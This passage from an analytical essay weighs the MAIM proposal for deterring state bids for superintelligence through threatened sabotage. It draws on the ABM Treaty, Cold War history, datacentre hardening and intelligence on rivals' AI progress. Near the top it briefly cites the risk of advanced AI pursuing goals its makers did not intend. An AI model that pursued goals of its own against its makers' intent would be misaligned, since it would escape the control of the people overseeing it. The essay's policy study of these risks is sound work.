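Hendrycks and Khoja treat the risk of losing control of AI as another reason for rivals to intervene, which strengthens the threat of sabotage. But the threat may not remove that risk, because states would probably go on developing AI below whatever level provoked an attack, whereas warheads can sit in their silos for as long as a stand-off lasts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) rates a regime of threatened sabotage as probably safer than an international arms race, but warns that countries could still build advanced AI that pursues goals its makers did not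 intend.

So most of the points on the list still hold, though sometimes for different reasons than Wildeford and Delaney gave. The reader who defended MAIM granted that limited visibility and doubts about whether attacks would work make it less stable than MAD. This reader thought these problems were minor for now, while security is terrible and only a few datacentres matter, but that states would eventually have to deal with them.

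### If stopping costs as much as being stopped

The strongest objection to MAIM, which doesn't depend on its likeness to MAD, is that a state would lose its AI project by halting it, just as it would through sabotage. By contrast, a state that refrains from a nuclear attack keeps its cities and its army. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, say that halting would bring "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". If so, the state may as well continue the project and risk sabotage.

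The size of the problem depends on what sabotage would cost beyond the project itself. As an illustration, suppose that winning the race is worth V to the builder, that halting is worth zero, and that successful sabotage costs the builder a further K. If p is the chance that rivals succeed in stopping the project, racing is worth:

(1 − p) × V − p × K

Racing therefore pays unless p exceeds **V ÷ (V + K)**. For a prize worth 100, the thresholds are:

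| Added loss from sabotage (K) | Racing pays unless the chance of successful sabotage exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

A loss of 10 might stand for ruined chips and wasted electricity. A loss of 1,000, ten times the value of the prize, would have to be something like a major war. Pure denial therefore has to work almost every time to deter a builder, while a threat of severe punishment can deter one who thinks the punishment is fairly unlikely.

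Abecassis doubts that sabotage would be nearly that reliable. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. It would be hard to get malicious code onto all of the hardware, since different companies may use different kinds of chip, and an operator could cut the power before the code spread. He has also taken part in tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis as governments or companies. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI covertly, but both continued development more slowly. He had not seen even physical strikes stop it. Abecassis admits that the sample is small, and the results of these exercises depend heavily on what the organisers assume sabotage can do.

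A builder can also try again. If sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each attempt and the builder makes three independent attempts, the chance of stopping all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent. That is too low to deter the builder unless the repeated failures add a lot to K.

The threat might still deter a builder that is averse to risk. With K at 10 and an 80 per cent chance of successful sabotage, racing is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12 on average, but it fails four times out of five. Abecassis accepts that cautious leaders might refuse such a gamble, especially if racing could also start a wider conflict. But he thinks fear or ambition could equally make them accept risks they would normally avoid, and a government that expects its rival to win the race has little reason to see halting as the cautious choice.

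Otherwise, the rivals must raise K. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably need threats against things other than AI to be strong enough, which would turn it into deterrence by punishment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours mutual deterrence over a race, similarly warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. MAIM would then resemble MAD much more closely and share the danger that made MAD frightening.

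Abecassis notes that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment, but this gives little reason to expect a threat of sabotage to be stable. Denial has that reputation largely because of defensive measures, such as arming an ally or fortifying a border, whereas sabotage denies a rival its project through an attack on the rival's own territory.

### Deterrence or attrition?

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. They imagine a state determined to race no matter what. Its rivals interfere with its work in increasingly severe ways, so it learns how alarmed they are. The state must spend heavily to protect the project even if the worst attacks never come, which leaves less for research. If the rivals reserve their most severe threats for especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, the state also has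 a reason to choose a safer method.

The first two effects are attrition, because a government left with fewer working chips and a bigger security budget races more slowly but doesn't decide to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* allows that countries might keep each other's AI weak by carrying out sabotage, or that the threat alone might lead them to police themselves. Only self-policing resembles what MAD is supposed to have done. The tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes produced attrition.

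A slowdown on both sides is poor evidence that deterrence has worked. *Against racing to AGI* contrasts a race, in which each state tries to slow its rival, with mutual deterrence, in which both slow themselves down. An outsider could find the two hard to tell apart, since racing states that keep sabotaging each other would also progress more slowly.

Steering a state towards safer methods is deterrence in the ordinary sense, and it escapes much of the equal-cost objection. The builder no longer has to choose between racing and having nothing. If a slower, safer project is worth H, racing pays unless the chance of successful sabotage exceeds:

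(V − H) ÷ (V + K)

With V at 100, K at 10 and H at 60, the threshold falls from 91 to 36 per cent, so sabotage could deter even if it failed more often than it succeeded.

This works only if rivals leave the slower project alone. If they sabotage it too, H falls towards zero and the original problem returns. The builder must also believe that its rivals will not start a recursion of their own, since a careful project might be worthless against an opponent with superintelligence. The threat therefore has to come with a believable promise of restraint. Abecassis suggests studying whether states could combine threats with inducements such as shared benefits. This is probably the best case for MAIM as deterrence, but its aim is much narrower than stopping all work towards superintelligence. It also needs a boundary between safe and risky methods that both sides can recognise.

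Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect a state to race regardless of the consequences if it foresees the full response they describe, which goes beyond sabotage. If the state protects its project and refuses to negotiate, they say, others would have proof of its belligerence and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". They don't specify these steps, but more of the same sabotage would make little sense against a project that is now well protected, so the final threat looks much more like punishment than denial.

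### Later positions

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate that he wrote after the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja, drops the seven-part comparison with MAD. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) He treats their case as one that stands without the analogy. For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging, and he divides the prediction into three claims, each of which takes the previous ones as given:

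- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely).
- China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months. This estimate is closer to the chance of a period of attrition followed by a settlement than to the chance that deterrence will work. His second claim requires attacks to cause the delay, so it would be false if the threat led the United States to hold back before China had attacked anything.

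Delaney's reasons for doubt have changed less than his framework. He still thinks that unclear red lines and fear of escalation could hold China back from sabotage, and that hardened or widely scattered datacentres could let the United States carry on despite it. He now discusses the counterarguments more fully, including that an ambiguous threat may deter and that mild attacks may show a rival's limits. His main objections no longer include problems of attribution, which he and Wildeford had counted against MAIM.

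The numbers are personal judgements, and informed readers disagree with them in both directions. One commenter on the review estimates about 60 per cent for milder forms of sabotage, and expects a few years of persistent cyberattacks while both countries still progress fairly smoothly, then a rapid and probably secret advance once sabotage stops working. Another commenter doubts that China's leaders would ever be confident enough of the first claim to risk a war over it.

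Delaney separates whether MAIM will happen from whether anyone should want it. His answer to the second question depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one values a future shared with China. For someone who mainly wants time for safety research, a delay from attrition is as useful as one from deterrence. But attrition requires repeated attacks, and each could start a larger conflict.

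Some of the RAND critics use the nuclear analogy to argue for resilience. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and to make their systems resilient enough that an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilized the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to deter bids for sole superintelligence, whereas Mazarr wants them to deter the attacks meant to stop such bids.

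## Does nuclear history favour leaving AI projects open to attack?

MAIM can deter a state only while rivals can disable its AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to reach formal understandings that they will not fortify large datacentres. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear missiles. But both governments left only their cities exposed. They spent heavily on protecting the missiles and submarines they would use to retaliate, and many strategists thought that peace depended on this protection too.

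### What the ABM Treaty limited

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It barred each side from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could have two small defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptor missiles and 100 launchers in each. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* says this was to stop them from growing into a regional defence. The treaty also banned interceptors at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers. New early warning radars had to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could have helped to guide interceptors, according to the Center for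 Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017).

A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose to defend a field of missile silos in North Dakota and left Washington undefended. It closed the site in 1976, after only a few months of full operation.

One worry about missile defences was that they would speed up the arms race. In the 1960s Glenn Kent, an air force general, spent most of a year studying ways to limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack, including missile defences and fallout shelters. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the main conclusion was that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such measure with a larger attack, and for less money than the measure cost. Each new defence would therefore have led the Soviet Union to build more missiles.

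The other worry was about surprise attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200 of them. If one side fires everything at the other's cities, 800 warheads get through, so the defence hardly helps the victim. But if the attacker aims at the victim's missiles instead, it might destroy 850 warheads, because one hit can destroy several on the same missile. The victim can then fire only 150 back, and the attacker's defence can stop them all. A missile defence is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first, and a government that sees its rival building one may suspect the rival of planning a first strike.

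Either side could leave the treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush used this clause, and the United States withdrew in June 2002. According to the encyclopedia article *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, his administration cited the risk of nuclear blackmail by a rogue state. The United States has since put interceptors in Alaska, in California and on ships, while Russia has kept its Moscow defences and developed a newer system. In 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and presented them as an answer to the American withdrawal.

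An agreement to leave datacentres open could also fail because of third parties. Governments have to protect AI projects from terrorists and criminals, and Hendrycks and colleagues want tighter security to keep model weights away from rogue actors. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants defence and intelligence agencies to help set guidelines for protecting weights from theft, and to test them in a government facility. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience also matters because countries well prepared for AI accidents and misuse could outperform those that took an early lead.

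Vetting staff and isolating networks would keep out saboteurs as well as thieves. Moderate security might stop a criminal gang but not a great power's intelligence service, though a company would find it hard to aim for that level.

### Exposed cities and protected weapons

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, gave the best-known argument for protecting nuclear forces. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he argued against the common belief that peace would follow automatically once both sides had nuclear weapons. To deter an attack, he wrote, a state needs "a capability to strike second". Enough of its weapons must survive a surprise attack, and someone must still be able to order their use. Those weapons must then reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy their targets.

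One of the journalists whom Wohlstetter criticised, Richard Rovere, had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter put a bomber's chance of surviving the attack at about one in a million, even if the ten stood at ten separate places in extremely strong shelters. This sounds like an exaggeration, but Rovere's numbers allow a thousand missiles for each bomber. If each missile has only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying its target, the bomber's chance of surviving all of them is:

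0.986^1000 = **0.00000075**, or about one in 1.3 million

A force as weak as this invites attack, because an enemy who strikes first no longer has to fear retaliation.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had also worked at RAND, studied how a war that neither side wanted could start. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, remarked that novelists had been more explicit about this than analysts. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he explained it by the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If both sides park their bombers in the open, each would gain by striking first and knows that the other would too. Each may then strike because it fears that the other is about to, even if neither is aggressive. Protecting the bombers removes the pressure to strike first. Schelling concluded that weapons that can kill only civilians are less likely to start a war than weapons that can destroy the other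 side's forces.

The ABM Treaty allowed both sides to protect their nuclear weapons. It set no limit on strengthening silos or hiding submarines, and it permitted interceptors around a missile field. When the United States had to choose between defending its capital and some of its missiles, it chose the missiles. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for leaving datacentres exposed only if they are more like cities than missiles.

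### Is a datacentre more like a city or a bomber base?

The best argument for using the ABM Treaty as a precedent is that AI datacentres resemble cities. Destroying them would leave the attacker no safer from retaliation, but their exposure gives the owner a reason to behave. If China destroyed the largest American AI datacentres tomorrow, the United States would still have its submarines, bombers and hackers. A rival also loses nothing by waiting as long as the project is far from finished. Fortifying a datacentre would be alarming for much the same reason as building a missile defence, since the owner would be escaping a threat that had restrained it.

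But the Soviet Union had little to gain from destroying Chicago in peacetime, so it could leave the city alone indefinitely. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence would gain a lot from destroying the datacentre producing it, and would gain most by acting before the project is complete, as an air force does by hitting bombers before they take off. If two states have exposed projects close to completion, each must also worry that the other will sabotage its project and then finish alone. Schelling's reciprocal fear would apply to AI projects as it did to bombers, although a state whose project was sabotaged would keep its other weapons.

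The comparison with a bomber base will become stronger if armed forces come to depend on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend carefully integrating AI into command and control, which they call "increasingly essential" for military strength. If a state followed all their advice, the chips it had agreed to leave exposed might also run its cyber defences or help to direct its missiles. Attacking those chips would then be a step towards disarming the state. Governments could protect military datacentres and leave the big training sites open, but chips that run a model can often help to train one, so a state could continue its AI project in the protected datacentres.

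An unfinished AI project is probably most like a plant that makes material for nuclear bombs, and the superpowers never agreed to leave such plants open to attack. The Soviet Union even built plutonium reactors inside a mountain near Krasnoyarsk. By the time they were running, both sides had so many bombs that protecting a few reactors made little difference to the nuclear balance.

Protection caused more alarm when the owner did not yet have a bomb. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and in 2012 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity" in which Israel could no longer stop its programme by force. This is close to the reaction that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, because it puts pressure on a rival to attack while it still can. But Israel did not attack then, and Fordow was not bombed until June 2025, when the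 United States used very heavy bunker-busting bombs that Israel does not have. Building inside a mountain alarmed Iran's enemies, but it may also have protected the plant for more than a decade. A government that expects attacks on its AI project could give more weight to that protection than to the alarm.

### City avoidance

To support their advice on remote datacentres, Hendrycks and colleagues write that the superpowers deliberately put missile silos and command facilities far from large populations. They call this principle "city avoidance".

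This history is only partly right. Most American silos were in thinly populated parts of the Great Plains, but the Air Force had other reasons for putting them there, including that the distance from the coast gave more warning of missiles from Soviet submarines. It also put eighteen Titan II missiles in a ring around Tucson, Arizona. The claim about command facilities is weaker still. The Pentagon is across the river from Washington, and the headquarters of the American bomber and missile force was on the edge of Omaha.

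In nuclear strategy, city avoidance usually means not targeting cities, which is how Hendrycks used the term on the podcast. McNamara set out the doctrine in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962. He argued that if the United States spared Soviet cities at first, while keeping enough weapons to destroy them later, Soviet leaders would have a reason to spare American cities.

The doctrine, also known as "no cities", drew criticism almost at once. Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power*, describes outrage in London and Paris, where governments thought the United States wanted to end their independent control of their nuclear forces. Worse, McNamara sounded as though he were planning to strike first. Missiles aimed at Soviet missiles are most useful before the Soviet missiles are launched, so the Kremlin and other critics asked why the United States would wait to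 be attacked. McNamara later emphasised assured destruction instead.

Mixing up the two meanings does not make the advice about siting wrong, and the advice may even work better for datacentres than it did for silos. American studies in the 1970s estimated that fallout from a nuclear attack on the silos could kill millions of people downwind, whereas a conventional missile that hits a datacentre in the desert would kill few people beyond the site. But McNamara's trouble with "no cities" applies here too. A plan to attack only weapons is easier to carry out than a plan to destroy cities because it is less terrible, and putting datacentres in remote places could likewise make an attack on them more likely by making it less deadly.

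### Could a state protect its datacentres anyway?

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that hardening datacentres would succeed. They write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacentre against hypersonic missiles, so a state would have to build deep underground. They estimate that this would take three to five times as long as usual, adding several years, and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The owner could hardly expand the site if it later needed ten times as many chips. Rivals could still sabotage construction, recruit insiders, hack the finished datacentre, or threaten something unrelated to AI.

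Even if hardening is this hopeless, Hendrycks and colleagues argue for an agreement against it because mere rumours of fortification could make rivals fear a bid for dominance. The ABM Treaty supports this argument, since the superpowers thought missile defences worth limiting even though Kent had already found them a poor investment. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't show how they reached their estimates of cost and delay, and the estimates concern a single enormous site.

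An owner could spread the project out instead. Wohlstetter was sceptical about relying on this for bombers, because an extra base cost far more than the extra weapon an enemy needed to destroy it. The same sum looks bad for datacentres. As an invented example, suppose that a company splits $50 billion of equipment equally among ten sites, and that a rival can destroy each site with three missiles costing $40 million apiece. The rival then spends:

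- 3 × $40 million = **$120 million** to destroy $5 billion of equipment at one site
- 10 × $120 million = **$1.2 billion** to destroy all of it

Dispersal forces the rival to hit ten places with thirty missiles, where three missiles would once have been enough. The attack is clearly still affordable, but Wohlstetter accepted that dispersal could help by forcing an attacker to mount a larger raid, which was easier to detect and harder to coordinate. A larger raid on datacentres would also look much more like the start of a war, and that might worry the attacker more than the price of the missiles. Dispersal would give less protection against hackers if the same malicious code could reach every site.

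Mazarr thinks the AI industry is already too spread out for the threat to be believable. In his view, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A rival would not need to hit hundreds if only a few sites could train the most advanced models, but developers have started splitting training between sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several datacentres in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. Companies do this to get more chips and electricity than one site can supply, so dispersal may continue even if they don't fear an attack.

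The Chinese technology company Tencent began operating an underground datacentre in 2018, in tunnels inside a hill in Guizhou province. This shows that companies are willing to build datacentres underground. It does not refute the estimates of Hendrycks and colleagues, because storing and serving data in the tunnels is much easier than supplying power and cooling there for the largest AI training runs.

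### RAND's case for resilience

Frelinger and Mueller call their proposal "AGI Rideout", after the Cold War idea of forces that could ride out an attack and then respond. They want the United States to be able to do something similar during the transition to AGI. They think an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is dangerous for the United States itself. Their strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Its aim is to avoid disaster during the transition and keep American leaders' options open, not to win the race or slow it down.

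An unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), gives more detail on the measures, which include hardening, redundancy, dispersal, protection of key staff, and two new government bodies to watch for threatening uses of AI and speed up countermeasures. According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller also point out that a sprint for AGI assumes that the United States will get there first, the benefits will come quickly, rivals will not attack in the meantime, the advantage will last, and society will cope with the disruption. If these assumptions were independent and each were 80 per cent likely to hold, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8^5, or 33 per cent.

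The reviewer objects that China might see hardening as preparation for a breakout. Wohlstetter noticed a similar problem with nuclear forces. In *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), he accepted that a force able to blunt a badly started enemy attack might suggest an intention to strike first, unless its owner also had a very strong second-strike capability. Countermeasures against a rival's AI-enabled weapons could look just as threatening. The reviewer's other main objection is that if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, riding out the transition may only postpone defeat.

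Mazarr calls his own proposal "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, covering accidents and misuse as well as Chinese projects, and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. But Mazarr emphasises resilience most. For AI projects, this means hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending them. For society, it includes stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, and practice in working through disruption.

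Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other so little. His confidence rests largely on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps, and faster in some fields than in others, so that no single moment will let one state dominate. If he is right, a rival gains little by attacking an AI project and loses little when its owner protects it. But the same protection could be very dangerous if a fast intelligence recursion is possible. A government that expected the leader to become unbeatable within a year would believe it was losing its last chance to intervene once the leader's datacentre was hardened. It would have a strong reason to attack during construction, and the leader's promise of restraint would do little to reassure it.

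Hiding AI projects is the hardest part of Mazarr's plan to reconcile with reassurance. Under the ABM Treaty, each side used its own satellites and other monitoring to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to obstruct this by deliberate concealment. The superpowers hid their submarines at sea, but each could count the other's as they left the shipyards. If the United States hid its datacentres, China would have to trust American promises about projects it could not count. Openly built reserve datacentres would cause less suspicion, although they would weaken the threat of sabotage just as much.

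## Could states see a rival's progress in time to act?

A state that relies on MAIM has to notice a rival's bid for superintelligence while it can still sabotage it. If it notices too late, it can't carry out its threat. If it mistakes a harmless project for such a bid, it may attack that project. Critics of MAIM call this the problem of observability, meaning how well a state can tell what a rival's AI project is doing and how close the project is to a dangerous capability.

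### Arnold's four problems

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that the United States and China could monitor each other's AI progress well enough to act in time. He thinks MAIM could work if its supporters fixed this weakness. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits.

Arnold's most basic worry is that the two countries could miss some of each other's progress. Chips, computing power and datacentres are the easiest parts of an AI project to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data, which satellites can't photograph. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the Chinese company had built it with comparatively little hardware.

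The size of a datacentre also becomes a worse guide over time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a project would need only a twenty-seventh as much, and a state still watching for datacentres of the original size could miss it. Sudden jumps are even harder to plan for. According to the same team, one new design, the transformer on which today's language models are based, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

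Progress might also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. Arnold mentions the extreme case, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which they think is plenty of time to disrupt it. States could photograph a building site in that time, but they may not be able to find out what the building is for, convince a president and prepare an attack.

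A state would also have to watch many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. He thinks China has the easier job, because American companies guard their secrets badly and the Chinese state can watch its own citizens more closely. Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models helps American agencies, but a published model shows only what a company has already finished.

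Arnold also worries that spying is itself provocative. A spy who can check a project's progress can probably also steal its methods, so the government being spied on may suspect theft even when its rival only wants reassurance. Each government would try to keep the other's spies out, and might spread false information to make its project look less advanced than it is.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely first on espionage. They write that a state could spy on most AI companies with one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the messaging program many of them use. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. They hope that AI systems will do the inspecting later, when dangerous projects need less hardware. Arnold objects that these AI inspectors don't exist yet, and might not exist until after the danger has arrived.

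In their reply to Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, and a good reason to want better monitoring even if one rejects MAIM. But deterrence depends on good visibility more than an ordinary race does. A builder has little reason to hold back if it expects to go unnoticed, or if it expects rivals to attack by mistake, since restraint would not then protect the project.

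### How often would an alarm be right?

Arnold imagines that American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. Such mistakes could be common even if the warning sign were a good one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of suspected projects are dangerous, and that the sign appears in 80 per cent of dangerous projects and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 suspected projects:

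- 50 are dangerous, and 40 of these show the sign
- 950 are harmless, and 95 of these show the sign
- the share of alarms that are true is 40 ÷ (40 + 95) = **30%**

The sign is eight times as common in dangerous projects as in harmless ones, but there are nineteen times as many harmless projects, so most projects that show the sign would be harmless. Analysts would also miss ten dangerous projects that do not show it.

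They could wait for a second sign, equally reliable and unrelated to the first. About 32 dangerous projects and 10 harmless ones would show both, so roughly 77 per cent of alarms would be true. But the analysts would now miss 18 dangerous projects and lose time waiting. Unrelated signs are also hard to find. For example, a company that buys a lot of chips will use a lot of electricity whatever it is doing with them.

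A frightened government might attack on the first sign rather than wait, even if it knew that most of its alarms were false. Leaving aside the risk of retaliation, it has reason to do so if failing to stop a dangerous project would be more than 95 ÷ 40, or about 2.4, times as bad as attacking a harmless one. Anyone who shares Hendrycks and Khoja's view of sole superintelligence would put the ratio far higher.

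### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies raised a false alarm of their own in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In February 1959 Khrushchev claimed his country was mass-producing such missiles. Many Americans came to believe that a "missile gap" would soon leave the United States open to a surprise attack.

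Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a secret CIA history released in 2011, compares the forecast that intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had. The Air Force thought the joint forecast was too low for the later years.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
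| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The American forecasters had good evidence that the Soviet Union was still testing its first long-range missile, the SS-6, and assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely. But Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few, probably because the SS-6 was enormous and could not hold its fuel for long.

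By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected missile sites and could confirm only the test range, but this did not settle the argument. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, who should have been noticed. The Air Force replied that the agencies were looking in the wrong places. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and on 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot one down before it could reach two of the places where launch sites were under construction.

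Satellites began to fill the gap that August, though their first pictures were less sharp than the U-2's. The CIA also had a source inside Soviet military intelligence, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, who told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. That September, a new interagency estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, since published by the US State Department, cut the current figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. It forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the true number. The Air Force still put the current figure at about 50. The agencies had good coverage of only a little over half of the likely areas, and they had not previously suspected two of the five sites they now listed as confirmed or possible.

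Supporters of MAIM can take some encouragement from this, since satellites and a well-placed spy did correct the mistake, but it took four years. The delay was tolerable because the United States was responding to the supposed gap by building its own missiles, which did the Soviet Union no immediate harm. If US policy had been to sabotage the Soviet programme once it looked dangerous, the United States might have done so in 1960, when the Soviets had four launchers.

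Better intelligence might not have calmed everyone. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) maintained that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. Senators who wanted more military spending had little reason to accept reassuring news, and John Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

AI would also change the motive for deception. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to frighten the United States, but anyone building a superintelligence under threat of sabotage would want to look weak. Rivals would then have to find a hidden project, which is harder than disproving an exaggerated claim.

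### Open Skies, offered and accepted

Hendrycks and colleagues offer the Open Skies Treaty as a model of mutual observation, in which unarmed flights showed that "neither side was hiding missile deployments". The Soviet Union refused when the United States first proposed such flights. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower suggested that the two countries exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. He partly wanted to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament, according to the scholarly article *Open Skies*. Khrushchev called the idea an "espionage plot", according to History.com's *Eisenhower Presents His Open Skies Plan*.

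The US State Department's account of the U-2 incident attributes the refusal to an established Soviet policy of rejecting international inspection in any form. The policy made military sense because the United States had by far the larger arsenal, and inspection could have helped American planners locate targets. Eisenhower began sending U-2s over the Soviet Union without permission the following year.

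NATO members and former Soviet allies did not sign the Open Skies Treaty until March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union broke up, and it took effect in 2002. It required at least 72 hours' notice to the country being overflown and limited the resolution of the cameras. By then the United States and Russia had been using satellites to count each other's missiles for decades. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists it among the agreements abandoned before Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of the last major nuclear treaty.

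The Soviet Union rejected open skies in 1955, at the height of its rivalry with the United States. Russia accepted them when the rivalry had eased, and both countries gave them up as it returned. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues depends on openness between states that are threatening to sabotage each other, which is closer to the situation in 1955. Satellites are a better precedent because they could observe the Soviet Union without its permission.

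### Why states refuse inspectors

Khrushchev's suspicion was typical. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons because inspections often can't show that a state is keeping its promise without revealing information the other side could use to defeat it.

They found this in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. The same powers failed to limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers and only inspectors inside the factories could have detected the change. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have exposed how embarrassingly low its own stocks of weapons were. During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but a similar negotiation succeeded in 1972, after satellites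 had made inspectors unnecessary.

Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model shows when a state's own intelligence is good enough to support a deal. Suppose a state has promised not to arm and is tempted to do so secretly. Its programme succeeds in any period with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the other side detects it with probability τ. Without inspectors, a deal can last only if:

δ × [λ + (1 − λ) × τ] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

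On the left is what the cheat stands to lose. S is the value that the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for good behaviour. On the right is the temptation, where G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than without a deal, and k is the cost of trying. Both sides value the next period at δ times the present one. With δ at 0.9, S at 2 and k at 0.1, the chance of detection must be at least:

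| Chance that cheating succeeds each period (λ) | Gain from success (G) | Detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 31% |
| 20% | 7 | 56% |
| 30% | 7 | 99% |

The figures are invented, but the model clearly implies that detection must be better when the prize is larger or the programme is faster. A recursion that led to superintelligence would involve both. Spying would then probably be too unreliable, and a deal would need inspectors. The model also assumes that monitors never raise false alarms, which Arnold fears more than any other mistake except the one the model includes.

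Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq before the 2003 war is the most worrying for MAIM. The United States wanted to inspect Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. But he lived in the palaces, the office also protected him, and the CIA had used earlier inspections to help people plotting against him. He obstructed the inspectors to stay alive, and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

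Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would help states to obtain inspections. But in Iraq, inspections were so dangerous for Saddam because the United States was threatening him. An inspector who learns how a datacentre is cooled, which software controls its chips and who has access to them has learned most of what a saboteur needs. A builder might still admit inspectors if it were certain to be attacked otherwise, but a rival would have to convince it that the inspection was not preparation for an attack.

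### Seeing a datacentre and knowing what it does

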